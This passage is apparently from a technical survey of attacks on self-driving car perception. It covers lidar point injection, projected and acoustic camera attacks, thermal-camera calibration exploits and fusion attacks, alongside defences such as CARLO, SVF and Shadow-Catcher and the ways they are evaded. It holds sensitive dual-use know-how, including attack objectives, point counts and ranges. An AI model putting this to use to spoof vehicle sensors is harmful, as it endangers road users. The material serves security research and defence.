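Since the detectors ignore occlusion, another program can check for it afterwards. CARLO, the first of two defences that Sun and colleagues proposed, checks, for each box the detector reports, whether the lidar's pulses behaved as if something solid were there. It needs no retraining and no access to the network's internals.

The more thorough of its two tests divides the box into cells 25 centimetres on a side. A cell counts as free if at least one pulse travelled through it on the way to its echo. The test then computes the free share of the box:

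f = number of free cells / number of all cells

A box 4 metres long, 1.75 metres wide and 1.5 metres high has 16 × 7 × 6 = 672 cells. If it contains a real car, most pulses stop at the rear of the car and never reach nearly all the cells behind it. Perhaps 70 cells are free, so the free fraction f is 0.10. If the box contains 60 false points instead, most pulses pass between them and hit the road farther on. They might cross 470 cells, which raises f to 0.70. The counts of 70 and 470 are invented for illustration. In the KITTI training scans, the values of f for real cars and for 600 simulated fakes did not overlap, even after Sun and colleagues allowed for badly fitting boxes.

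This test took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a lidar that makes ten scans a second needs for a whole scan. CARLO therefore begins with a quicker test, which only counts points. It considers the frustum, the widening wedge of space that starts at the lidar and contains the box, and computes the share of its points that lie behind the box:

g = points behind / (points in front + points inside + points behind)

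Suppose 2,150 pulses enter the frustum. With a real car, 50 might hit the road in front of it, 2,000 might hit the car, and 100 might pass through the windows and hit something behind it. Then g is 100 / 2,150, or about 0.05. With a fake car of 60 points, 2,040 pulses would land behind the box, and g would be about 0.95.

The quick test takes around 5 milliseconds per box but is less reliable, because echoes from the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO uses it to decide the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to the thorough test. The average is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, so ten cars would still take 85 milliseconds if the computer checked them one after another.

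With CARLO in place, the attack's mean success rate was 5.5%. At the limit of 200 points, the rate fell from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. Fakes got past CARLO mainly because the detector had drawn inaccurate boxes around them. These errors were random and would be hard for an attacker to exploit.

CARLO rarely discarded real cars. At least 99.5% of the objects it discarded were fake, and the real ones were all at least 40 metres away. But the test scans contained fake cars, so this percentage is higher than it would be in ordinary traffic. If every scan contained one fake car, CARLO could have discarded up to about one real car every 200 scans, or every 20 seconds at ten scans a second. At 40 metres, a tracker could usually follow a car through one missed scan. CARLO also discarded some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed that one of them had reported as a vehicle.

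### SVF: starting from the sensor's own view

The second defence, sequential view fusion or SVF, changes the detector itself. It relies on the front view, an image of the scene as it appears from the lidar's position. A point (x, y, z) goes into this column and row of the image:

column = ⌊arctan(y / x) / Δθ⌋

row = ⌊arctan(z / √(x² + y²)) / Δφ⌋

Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses, and the brackets mean rounding down. A point's distance does not affect which pixel it lands in. With a Δθ of 0.2 degrees, a point 6 metres ahead and 0.6 metres to the left lands in column 28, and so does a point 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left. A van and the car it hides are therefore next to each other in the front view, however far apart they are on the road, and a convolutional network can learn the connection between them. A real car also fills a solid patch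 of the image, while false points are scattered among echoes from the road.

Earlier detectors had already combined a front view with a bird's-eye or three-dimensional view. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them on top of PointPillars, and the attack worked as well as before. When they blanked out the front-view information, the accuracy of both detectors dropped only slightly, because the networks had learned during training to rely mainly on the bird's-eye or three-dimensional view.

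SVF removes that choice by using the views in sequence. One network takes only the front view as input and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. The software adds this probability to each point's data, and the usual detector, PointPillars or PointRCNN, then processes the augmented point cloud. The mean success rate of the attack fell to about 2.3%, and with 200 points it stayed below 4.5%.

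This requires retraining and slightly reduces accuracy. The table gives the average precision for KITTI cars of moderate difficulty. Average precision is a score out of 100 that reflects both how many real cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

| Version | PointPillars | PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| With CARLO | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| With SVF | 74.1 | 76.6 |

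Sun and colleagues believed that better training could recover the loss. They judged that the additional missed cars would not affect driving.

They also tested both defences against attackers who know about them. The 2019 search, run against Apollo 5.0 with CARLO, succeeded less than 5% of the time. A modified search that also tried to get past CARLO did no better. They tested SVF's first network separately. It gave the points of real vehicles an average probability of about 0.73 and the points of optimised patterns less than 0.08. Patterns optimised against this network never reached 0.2.

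These tests are weaker than they sound because the searches could only rotate and shift a whole pattern. Defensive distillation had also looked strong until Carlini and Wagner tried better attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that someone might find a more powerful search and that neither defence comes with a guarantee. They expected both defences to fail if an attacker could produce a fake with a normal number of points, which they put at around 1,500 for a nearby car. They argued that the self-driving car should brake anyway in that case.

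### Outside the range of five to eight metres

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt CARLO and SVF from the published descriptions and confirmed that both greatly reduce the attack's success at 5 to 8 metres. They then placed the fake cars farther away. At 30 metres, with 200 false points, CARLO was hardly better than guessing.

Under the inverse-square rule, a real car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns only about 80 at 30 metres, so an attacker with 200 points can match a real car at that distance. Sun and colleagues expected their defences to fail once attackers could do this, and at longer range they already could. A fake car 30 metres away is less urgent than one at 6 metres, but if it seems to approach quickly over several scans, it may trigger braking before it is close enough for CARLO to recognise it as fake.

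Hallyburton and colleagues showed in simulation that an attacker with 200 points could make CARLO, a defence that deletes fake objects, delete real cars too. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time for cars 50 metres away. This is arguably worse than detecting a car that isn't there, because the self-driving car may hit something rather than stop unnecessarily. CARLO also missed at least 92% of the fakes in their own frustum attack, which targets systems that combine cameras with lidar.

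### Shadows

Hau and colleagues based their defence, also called Shadow-Catcher, on the empty region behind a solid object. They went through 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found such a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. Its length follows from similar triangles:

l = d × h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the height of the lidar. If the lidar is mounted 2 metres high and the far side of a 1.5-metre-high car is 10 metres away, the car's shadow is 30 metres long. With 60 or even 200 false points at close range, the lidar still receives echoes from the road across most of the area that a real car's shadow would cover.

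Shadow-Catcher examines the first 20 centimetres above the ground in an object's expected shadow and scores the region. Points near the middle of the shadow or close to the object count most, because stray echoes at the edges are common even behind real objects. In tests with 200 false points, it recognised 94% of the fake objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real ones, taking 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. If the errors were independent, a scene with ten real objects would produce a false alarm in about half of all scans.

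Hau and colleagues used shadows mainly to catch smaller fake objects. A pedestrian in KITTI has 206 points on average, roughly as many as an attacker could inject, and they found that CARLO, which relies on the large boxes and dense points of cars, was poor at detecting fake pedestrians. Shadow-Catcher recognised fake pedestrians and cyclists about as well as fake cars. But Hau and colleagues put its safe limit at about 10 metres, because farther out an attacker with 200 points could produce a convincing shadow as well.

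Hallyburton and colleagues could not reproduce Shadow-Catcher's published accuracy. The original test used the true boxes from KITTI's labels, but a car has only the boxes that its detector draws. If a box is inaccurate, the expected shadow is in the wrong place. They found that Shadow-Catcher had only a limited ability to stop the 2020 attack when it used a detector's boxes. They also criticised Hau and colleagues for tuning the settings on the test data.

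### Other attacks and other lidars

*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared the defences on three attacks: the copied cars of 2020, a variant of the 2019 optimisation, and a specially shaped physical object. CARLO did best against the copied cars, the attack Sun and colleagues designed it to stop. Across the three attacks, the best earlier defence removed less than 30% of the fake cars for a comparable loss in normal detection.

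Xiao and colleagues argued that fixed rules struggle with hidden cars. A nearby real car usually has more points than a fake, but it can have few if it is behind another car. They therefore trained a small network to judge a detected object in pieces one metre square. The network receives the distance of every point, so it can learn how dense a real car should be at each range. If too few of the pieces look real, the software discards the object. This removed at least 70% of the fakes in most cases, a clear improvement, but an attacker still has a fair chance of succeeding.

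CARLO did even worse on a different lidar. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested it on nuScenes, whose lidar has 32 scan lines instead of KITTI's 64. It raised an alarm in 48% to 54% of the scans with a fake object and in about 47% of those without one, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a fake. They counted alarms per scan, so one misjudged car could make a scan with many cars a false alarm, which gives a higher false-alarm rate than counting per object would. But the share of fakes caught was also far below the roughly 95% that Sun and colleagues had measured.

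The attack's success may also depend on the lidar. Cho and colleagues reported that fake cars with up to 64 points succeeded less than 21% of the time, compared with more than 80% in the KITTI tests. Dense fakes of up to 200 points succeeded 96% to 97% of the time.

Occlusion checks that start from the detector's boxes also can't examine an object that the detector has missed. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that an attack that deleted all of an object's points succeeded every time, with or without CARLO. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) reversed the shadow idea to find hidden objects. Their method looks first for empty regions and then for whatever could have caused them. It still needs some of the object's points to remain, and *You Can't See Me* reports that a similar defence failed once all the points were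 gone.

ADoPT, a defence by Cho and colleagues, works without boxes. It predicts from the previous ten scans where the points should be and looks for clusters that match nothing in those scans. On nuScenes it detected between 85% and 98% of the fakes, depending on their type, with false alarms in 4.5% to 9.3% of normal scans. The tests used fakes that appear in a single scan, which are the easiest for such a method to detect. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per scan, during which a car at 43 km/h travels 25 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

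## 2020 to 2026: Fake objects for cameras and for systems that combine sensors

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT all examine the lidar's own data. A car with several kinds of sensor can also check them against each other, because a laser that adds 60 echoes to a point cloud doesn't add a car to the camera image. How much this helps depends on how easily attackers can create fake objects for cameras too, and on what the driving software does when its sensors disagree.

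### Pictures of people and stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues fooled commercial driver-assistance systems with ordinary pictures. They projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 miles per hour (29 km/h). The car braked to 14 miles per hour by itself. They also made a stop sign appear for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

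The projected pedestrian in this attack has the outline and colours of a real one, and the detector's training data presumably contained no projections labelled as fake. The attacker therefore needs no camera model, loss function or search. Eykholt and colleagues had to search for their 2018 sticker designs only because the stickers didn't look like stop signs.

The researchers varied how long a picture stayed visible. With a screen two metres in front of the car, the Tesla detected every projected stop sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, and it could detect signs that lasted only 125 milliseconds. That is shorter than the 200 milliseconds of constant detections that Jia and colleagues cited as a sensible minimum for starting a track. Either the car confirmed objects faster than that, or it treated signs differently from moving objects.

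The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which can't detect a flat picture on a road. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, reacting to anything the camera detected even if no other sensor confirmed it.

Their own defence uses only the camera. Four small networks check a detected object's light, context, surface and apparent depth, and a final step combines their outputs. In tests, this distinguished pictures from real objects with a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. A pair of cameras could also measure depth directly, and researchers later tested such stereo systems on the road.

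### Modelling what light can do to an image

Projected pictures work best in the dark. To optimise the light, an attacker has to know which colours the camera will record, just as Cao and colleagues had to measure which points a laser could add. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) measured these colours for light projected onto a real stop sign. SLAP is a removal attack, meant to make the detector miss the sign, but it shows how to measure what an attacker can make a camera record.

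They projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, one after another, and recorded what the camera saw. They then fitted a small neural network F to the recordings:

minimise Σ |F(s, p) − o|

Here s is the colour of the surface, p is the projected colour and o is the colour in the camera image. The sum runs over all measured combinations. F changes smoothly with p, so gradient descent can work backwards from the detector's scores, through the camera image, to the colours of the projected pattern.

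A projector can produce far fewer colours on a red sign than a printed sticker can, because most light on the sign produces some shade of red, while a sticker can also be black or white. Daylight narrows the range further. A typical office projector can light a square metre with about 2,000 lux, while a sunny day provides about 18,000, so the projection adds only about a ninth to the existing light.

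In dim conditions the detectors missed the stop sign in up to 99% of frames. Retraining the network on such examples stopped up to 80% of the attacks, but the network lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, sent light into the camera instead of onto an object. Bright light reflects between the surfaces of a lens and creates faint secondary images, known as lens flare. The camera's automatic exposure also responds to the light, which changes the brightness of the rest of the picture. They accounted for both effects when searching for the light pattern most likely to cause the error they wanted. Their success rate reached 100%, depending on the distance, but the targets were image classifiers, which don't have to find an object first. A follow-up study, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*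 (2023), used the same two effects to create spurious objects.

### Sound that blurs the picture

Many cameras contain a stabiliser. Small motion sensors measure how the camera shakes, and the stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture to compensate. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to make the motion sensors register false movements. The stabiliser then compensated for these movements, which blurred the picture.

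The attacker controls four false readings: acceleration sideways, vertically and along the line of sight, and the speed at which the camera seems to roll. Ji and colleagues worked out how far each one moves a pixel while the shutter is open:

sideways or vertical shift = f a T² / 2u

shift towards or away from the centre = r a T² / 2u

shift along an arc = r ω T

Here a is the false acceleration, ω the false rolling speed, T the exposure time, f the focal length and u the distance to the scene. In the last two formulas, r is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image or of the rotation.

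Ji and colleagues produced a false roll of 0.5 radians per second in one of their tests. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, that roll smears a pixel 500 pixels from the centre by about 8 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a false sideways acceleration of 1 g over the same exposure smears an object ten metres away by only half a pixel. By these formulas, false roll blurs a distant scene much more than false sideways acceleration does.

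The final picture B is the average of many slightly shifted copies of the sharp picture X:

B(i, j) = 1/(n + 1) × Σ X(i + pₖ, j + qₖ)

The sum runs over n + 1 moments during the exposure, and pₖ and qₖ are the combined vertical and horizontal shifts at moment k. The attacker can only smear colours already in the image, so they search for a smear that the detector misclassifies as an object.

For a fake object, Ji and colleagues minimised:

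−w₁ × (S_box × S_class) / ΣU + w₂ × ‖B − X‖

S_box is the detector's confidence in the new box and S_class its confidence in the wanted class. Their product is the same quantity that Eykholt and colleagues had to push past a threshold. ΣU is the new box's total overlap with objects already detected, and dividing by it favours a new object over a relabelled real one. The last term favours weak blur, which requires weaker false readings, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance. (As printed, the fraction is undefined when the new box overlaps nothing, which is the ideal case, so a working program needs some way round this.)

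Ji and colleagues treated the detector as a black box, so they had no gradients. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the whole loss surface from the trials made so far. It picks the next trial where the estimate is low or very uncertain, tests it on the detector and updates the estimate. The method suits problems with few numbers to adjust. Cao and colleagues adjusted only three in 2019, and their gradient search kept getting stuck in local minima, which Bayesian optimisation can escape.

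The results for creating objects are much weaker than those for hiding them.

| Goal | Simulated blur on recorded road images | Real blur in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a chosen object | 100% | 98.3% |
| Create an object of any type that matters for driving | 87.9% | not reported |
| Create an object of one chosen type | 16.6% to 46.2%, depending on the detector and the images | 43.7% |

Blur easily destroys an outline, but it creates a convincing new one only if suitable colours are nearby. In simulation, the search created fake cars in 57.5% to 90.5% of images, but fake stop signs in only 0.5% to 16.5%. A smear can pass for the rough shape of a car more easily than for a red octagon.

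The 43.7% for real blur is the average of four videos, each five seconds long and recorded in a different place. The rate ranged from 17.1% for a truck on a city street to 75.7% for a bus at a crossroads. For each video, the researchers first photographed the scene and then ran the search for that view. The blur covers the whole picture, so an attack that creates a fake bus may also hide real traffic.

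The camera in these tests was a smartphone mounted in the car, with the sound source about ten centimetres away. Ji and colleagues estimated that a range of about 1.1 metres was feasible. They did not attack a camera built into a self-driving car, and wrote that it was "not clear what products today are at risk". Stabilisers in such cameras may also behave less simply than the model, which assumes that every false movement produces an exactly opposite correction.

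### Fake pedestrians from inside a thermal camera

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, and several companies, including Zoox and Nuro, have added them to their vehicles to detect people at night and in fog. The cameras process their images heavily before any neural network receives them. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) exploited this processing to create fake pedestrians without optimisation.

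The first weakness is in the calibration. The pixels of a thermal camera drift as the camera warms up and cools down, so the software keeps estimating each pixel's error and subtracts it from the image. The estimate is a running average:

new estimate = w × latest reading + (1 − w) × old estimate

The weight w was about 0.2 in one of the cameras. If a hot object stays in view for long enough, the camera treats its shape as an error and includes it in the estimate. After the object is gone, the camera keeps subtracting the shape until the next calibration, typically a few minutes later. A pixel that should have a brightness of 100 might then show 60, and a hot object with a human outline leaves a dark human figure in the image.

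The detectors reported a dark figure as a pedestrian, even though people usually look brighter than their surroundings in thermal images. In tests on recorded images, lowering the brightness by 40 steps was enough for a success rate of at least 80% on all three detectors, provided the figure was about the usual size of a pedestrian.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues also mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove 500 metres at 40 km/h. The figures below are the lowest rates among the three detectors.

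| Camera | Share of images with a fake pedestrian |
|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | at least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | at least 83.6% |
| FLIR Boson | at least 55.1% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 91% rate, but even the lowest of these rates is high for a moving car. The attacker doesn't have to follow the car, because the fake object is stored in its camera.

This persistence may also make the rest of the software less likely to treat the figure as real. The figure keeps the same place and size in every image, so a tracker should calculate that the pedestrian stays at a constant distance from the car and is therefore moving at the car's speed of 40 km/h. A planner might not brake for something that never gets closer. The study measured detections and did not test a tracker or a planner. If the car is stationary when the figure appears, as in the 2019 red-light scenario, the figure's apparent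 speed would be zero.

The second weakness is lens flare. In ordinary cameras, flare tends to take the shape of the aperture, usually a polygon. Thermal cameras have round apertures and special lens materials, and their flare keeps the shape of the hot object. A person-shaped heat source therefore creates a bright, person-shaped reflection on the opposite side of the image centre. When the camera was still, this reflection fooled the detectors in 61% to 100% of images. When a small ground vehicle carried the camera towards the source at 2.5 km/h, the rates fell to 76%, 28% and 24% for the three detectors. The source had to be within about two metres of the camera, so for now the attack is much less of a threat to a moving car.

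A third processing step can hide real people. The sensor distinguishes at least 16,000 levels of heat, but the detector receives an image with 256 levels of brightness. In some scenes the camera compresses the range in simple proportion:

brightness = α × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) × 255

I is the raw value of the pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image, and α is a constant, about 0.83 in one camera. A pedestrian with a raw value of 7,200 in a scene that runs from 6,000 to 8,000 has a brightness of 127. If a hot object raises the maximum to 16,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 25 and they nearly disappear. In the road test at 40 km/h, the detectors missed a real pedestrian in 93% to 100% of the images from two of the cameras.

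Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed a repair for each step. For example, the calibration can stop updating a pixel whose estimated error has been rising for too long, and the software can dim the spot directly opposite a very hot object. In their tests, these two repairs removed the false figures completely. They tested the repairs against the original attacks, so it is unknown how well they would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

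### When the sensors disagree

A car that combines sensors needs a rule for objects that only one sensor detects. Suppose a camera and a lidar each independently miss 5% of real objects. The table compares two simple rules.

| Rule | Real objects missed without an attack | Fake object in one sensor | Real object hidden from one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what either sensor detects | 0.25% | reported | reported |
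| Report only what both detect | 9.75% | rejected | missed |

The second rule stops fake objects that only one sensor detects, but it misses 39 times as many real objects and lets an attacker hide a car by fooling either sensor, so few engineers would accept it. The "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi and colleagues suspected in the Tesla corresponds to the first rule. Under that rule, a second sensor gives no protection against fake objects and gives attackers another sensor to fool.

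Real systems are less crude, but one sensor can still dominate the result. When two sensors measure the same distance, a standard method weights each measurement by its precision:

d = (d_c / σ_c² + d_l / σ_l²) / (1 / σ_c² + 1 / σ_l²)

Here d_c and d_l are the distances measured by the camera and the lidar, and σ_c and σ_l are their typical errors. If the camera puts a car at 40 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and the lidar puts it at 20 metres with a typical error of 10 centimetres, the combined estimate is 20.01 metres. This weighting is sensible in ordinary driving, but during an attack on the lidar the camera's correct measurement has almost no effect.

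Zhang and colleagues surveyed sensor attacks on cars, robots and drones, sorted them into 34 categories and noted the conditions under which each one affects the vehicle's movement. In five categories, the vehicle must rely on the attacked type of sensor alone. In at least 13 others, the attacked sensor must dominate the sensor fusion. A printed patch that creates a fake object requires a camera-only car, while lidar injection requires a system in which lidar dominates.

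Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, so no other type of sensor can correct a false detection. An attack on a Waymo car's cameras would also have to succeed against the system that combines camera data with data from the car's other sensors.

A neural network that combines sensors learns from its training data how much weight to give each one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that receive both a visible-light image and a thermal image. They digitally inserted fake pedestrians into the thermal images and left the visible-light images unchanged. The second image evidently made the attack less effective. The dark figures from the calibration attack succeeded in at most 56% of images on one network and 70% on the other, compared with up to 94% across the three thermal-only detectors.

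It hardly helped against the bright reflections, which succeeded in up to 91% and 98% of images. These were the highest rates across several distances and temperatures, with the pose that had worked best before. One of the two networks selects which sensor to rely on for each object, and the researchers think it gives the thermal image more weight because visible-light images are often useless in the dark. A strong thermal signal can then outweigh a visible-light image that shows nobody.

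### A fake car in line with a real one

Hallyburton and colleagues found that the earlier, simpler lidar attack, which places a fake car where the camera shows none, could not disrupt systems that combine a camera with lidar. They then designed the frustum attack, which falsifies only the lidar data, placing false points where the camera already detects a real vehicle.

A box in a camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. The box corresponds to a frustum, here a wedge that starts at the camera, and the real vehicle could be anywhere inside it, so the lidar has to supply the distance. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead and an attacker adds a cluster of lidar points 20 metres ahead in the same direction. The camera correctly detects a car in that direction, but the lidar data seem to place it at 20 metres.

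Hallyburton and colleagues tried this on three lidar-only detectors and five systems that combine lidar with a camera. The five cover three ways of combining the data:

- Semantic fusion uses what one sensor has recognised to guide the search in the other's data, for instance by looking for a car only among the lidar points inside a camera box.
- Feature fusion merges the two sensors' data inside a single network, before it has identified any objects.
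- Tracking fusion lets each sensor detect objects separately and combines the detections in the tracker.

The attack compromised all three kinds with only tens of false points and no knowledge of the software. The false points are consistent with the objects the camera detects, so they don't create the disagreement between sensors that fusion was supposed to reveal.

The attack needs a real vehicle in a suitable direction. On an empty road, the attacker has to use the older method that fusion can stop. Suitable vehicles are common in traffic, where sudden braking is also most likely to cause a rear-end collision.

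Apparent size in the camera image can still help expose the fake, because a car 20 metres away looks twice as tall as the same car 40 metres away. If a real car fills the wedge at 40 metres, the wedge at 20 metres is only half as wide as the car. A system that estimated distance from apparent size could detect this mismatch. Such estimates are rough, because vehicles differ in size and a camera box may cover only part of one, but a factor of two is a large discrepancy. The check would be less useful against a fake just a few metres in front of the real car.

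### One object that hides from both sensors

The frustum attack falsifies one sensor's data and exploits what the other sensor can't measure. Fooling both at once seems harder, and the usual argument for fusion as a defence assumes that an attacker can't do it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with a removal attack, computing the shape of a solid object, such as an oddly shaped traffic cone, that neither sensor's detector would report.

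A solid object suits this purpose because a camera and a lidar both record its shape. No laser or projector has to stay aligned with a moving car. In outline, the search was:

minimise E[L(t(S′))] + λ R(S′, S)

S is the original shape and S′ the altered one. L is the adversarial loss, computed on the combined system, and E is the average over small random rotations and shifts t. R is a penalty that keeps the surface smooth enough to manufacture. A separate limit stops the shape from changing too much.

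At each step, the researchers simulated how the object would look to the camera and which echoes it would return to the lidar, then ran both through the perception software. As in the 2019 attacks, they replaced the lidar pre-processing steps that block gradient descent with smooth approximations.

The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on 100 scenes from KITTI and four fusion algorithms from Apollo and Autoware. Objects designed for one algorithm also worked against the others in 75% of cases. Cao, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of at least 85% with 3D-printed objects in front of a real camera and lidar. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo 5.0 software stopped for an ordinary traffic cone but hit the altered one in all 100 runs.

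These results show that attacking two sensors at once is practical for hiding an object, but not that it is practical for creating one. A removal attack succeeds if both detectors give the object a low score, whereas an injection attack on both sensors needs two convincing false signals that match in the object's type and position. The projected pedestrians, the blurred images and the thermal figures affected only cameras, and the frustum attack needed a real car to produce the camera detection.

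Cao, Wang and colleagues also tested six existing defences that change the neural networks or their inputs. The best lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without harming normal detection. They expected that adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in other positions, would make such objects harder to design but would not fundamentally defeat the attack.

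## 2023 to 2026: More injected points, and lidars built to reject them

Cao and colleagues turned to optimisation in 2019 partly because their laser could produce only a small fraction of the points that a nearby car returns. By 2023, two teams could inject thousands of points into the same lidar, enough to copy a whole car. Meanwhile, manufacturers had started selling lidars that vary their pulses, mainly so that neighbouring lidars don't interfere with each other. This variation also makes it hard for an attacker to put a copied car where they want it.

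### Enough points for a whole car

*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) describes a laser attack that injects up to 4,200 points, 20 times as many as in earlier work. The team tested it on two commercial lidars and three detectors, and created fake objects in two ways.

One method was simple replay, in which, according to Guesmi and Shafique, the attacker records a real object with a lidar of the same model as the victim's, then injects the recorded points. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector but can only fake objects they have recorded.

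The other was a search like the one from 2019, except that each point could move separately. It needs fewer points than a recording. A lidar usually records at most one point in each direction it fires, and this search applies that limit, which the 2019 model ignored. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, a workshop paper from the same group, had already built the limit into the search.

*Continuous Frame Attack Demos*, a page of videos that appears to belong to the same project, shows a pedestrian-shaped cluster of false points beside a real pedestrian. The detector SECOND classifies both as pedestrians. Guesmi and Shafique report a 78.9% success rate for creating objects when both vehicles were moving slowly.

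In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues injected still more points into the VLP-16, between about 6,100 and 7,950 from distances of 2 to 10 metres. The points spanned more than 80 degrees, and they could arrange them in the shape of a car, a person or text.

That is close to the most the sensor can record over such an angle. The VLP-16 fires 16 pulses every 55.3 microseconds, so at ten turns a second it takes about 29,000 measurements per turn, about 6,400 of them in an 80-degree slice. The attacker had therefore falsified nearly every measurement in the slice, and could only get more points by covering a wider angle. A complete car needs only a small share of these points. The usual figure of 2,000 echoes per car comes from a lidar with 64 scan lines, and the VLP-16, with 16 lines, records only several hundred from the same car.

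*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider angle, using electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. The interference creates a false signal in the lidar's electronics, so the signal doesn't have to enter through the optics. More than 16,000 false points formed a wall almost all the way round a VLP-16 lidar.

Jin and colleagues call this five times the best laser result, which they put at under 3,000 points at the same rotation speed. Counts are comparable only at the same speed, because a lidar that turns more slowly takes more measurements per turn. But Sato and colleagues' 6,500 points are what one would expect from a VLP-16 turning ten times a second, the speed Jin and colleagues mention for their own sensor. If both sensors turned at that speed, the advantage is about 2.5 times.

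Jin and colleagues injected a wall of points and the shape of a pedestrian, but their injection tests measured how many points they could add and how well they could control the pattern, not whether a detector reported anything. They give the range of their attacks as about 4 metres, compared with more than 30 metres for laser attacks.

| Year | Study | Means | False points per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
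| 2017 | Shin and colleagues | laser | 10 |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues | laser | 60 reliable, about 100 in all |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | laser | 200 |
| 2023 | *PLA-LiDAR* | laser | 4,200 |
| 2023 | Sato and colleagues | laser | about 6,500 |
| 2024 | Jin and colleagues | electromagnetic interference | more than 16,000 |

### How accurately the points land

Sato and colleagues were the first to measure how accurately an attacker can place the points of a chosen pattern. On the VLP-16, each false point landed about 10 centimetres too near or too far, and the whole pattern also shifted by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan. They modelled the result as:

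x′ = x + (δ_point + δ_scan + δ_timing) · x / ‖x‖

Here x is the intended position of a point, measured from the lidar, x′ is where it appears, and x / ‖x‖ is the direction of the beam. All the errors are along that direction, because the attacker controls only when a false pulse arrives, and the lidar assigns the pulse to the direction it was pointing at that moment. The error δ_point differs for every point, while δ_scan is the same for all points in a scan. δ_timing is zero for the VLP-16 and large for some newer lidars.

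Hallyburton and colleagues had instead added random forward, sideways and upward errors in their simulations. Sato and colleagues found that this greatly overstated the errors, which made attacks look less successful than they would be with a well-adjusted laser.

A shift of 35 centimetres hardly matters to a detector, which processes one scan at a time, but it could matter to a tracker. If the shifts are independent, the fake car's distance typically changes by about 50 centimetres between scans. At ten scans a second, the fake car would appear to move at about 5 metres per second, sometimes towards the self-driving car and sometimes away from it. A Kalman filter would average out much of this apparent motion. Sato and colleagues didn't run their injected cars through a tracker, so it is hard to say how much would remain.

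### An assumption that held for one lidar

Sato and colleagues collected nine lidar models, from the VLP-16 of 2016 to the Helios of 2021, and reported injection measurements for seven.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points | Could the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | yes |
| VLP-32c | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | no |
| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | no |
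| Helios | random timing | 3,203 | no |
| L515 | random timing | 321 | no |
| OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | no |
| XT32 | pulse fingerprint | 113 | only a random part of it |

The counts are a poor guide to how secure the sensors are, because some lidars take many more measurements than others. The OS1-32's count is only 28 mostly because the team's laser didn't match the sensor's unusual wavelength. The last column is more informative. On the VLP-32c, every false pulse produced two points at the same distance, which ruins a carefully chosen shape even though the sensor has almost no protection.

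These measurements overturned two assumptions. The first was that attackers needed to exploit a weakness in the detector, because they couldn't inject enough points to imitate a realistic car. They no longer need one against the VLP-16. CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher all rely on fakes being sparse or imprecise, so Sato and colleagues expect them to fail against a dense copy. The second assumption, which overestimated attackers, was that they could place a chosen shape in lidars generally. Six of the seven models didn't allow it.

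Some lidars that Sato and colleagues didn't measure may be exceptions. Jin and colleagues list the RS-16 as having random timing, yet they report injecting a pedestrian shape into it. If the timing varies only slightly, the shape could stay recognisable. Waymo doesn't sell the lidars in its robotaxis, so Sato and colleagues couldn't test them.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

With timing randomisation, the lidar fires each pulse slightly earlier or later than it would on a regular schedule. This doesn't change the delay it measures for real echoes, because a pulse that leaves 10 nanoseconds late also comes back 10 nanoseconds late.

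A false pulse doesn't shift with the lidar's firing time. Suppose an attacker wants a point 6 metres away and times a pulse to arrive 40 nanoseconds after the lidar is due to fire. If the lidar fires 10 nanoseconds late, the false pulse arrives after only 30 nanoseconds, and the point appears at 4.5 metres. If it fires 10 nanoseconds early, the point appears at 7.5 metres. Each point gets a different error, so the flat back of a fake car becomes a cloud several metres deep.

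A pulse fingerprint is a pattern that a lidar adds to its own light so that it can recognise the echo. The XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement and to accept only a returning pair with the right gap between them. Sato and colleagues inferred this from the signal because they found no official documentation. The lidar will reject most false pulses from an attacker who doesn't know the gap.

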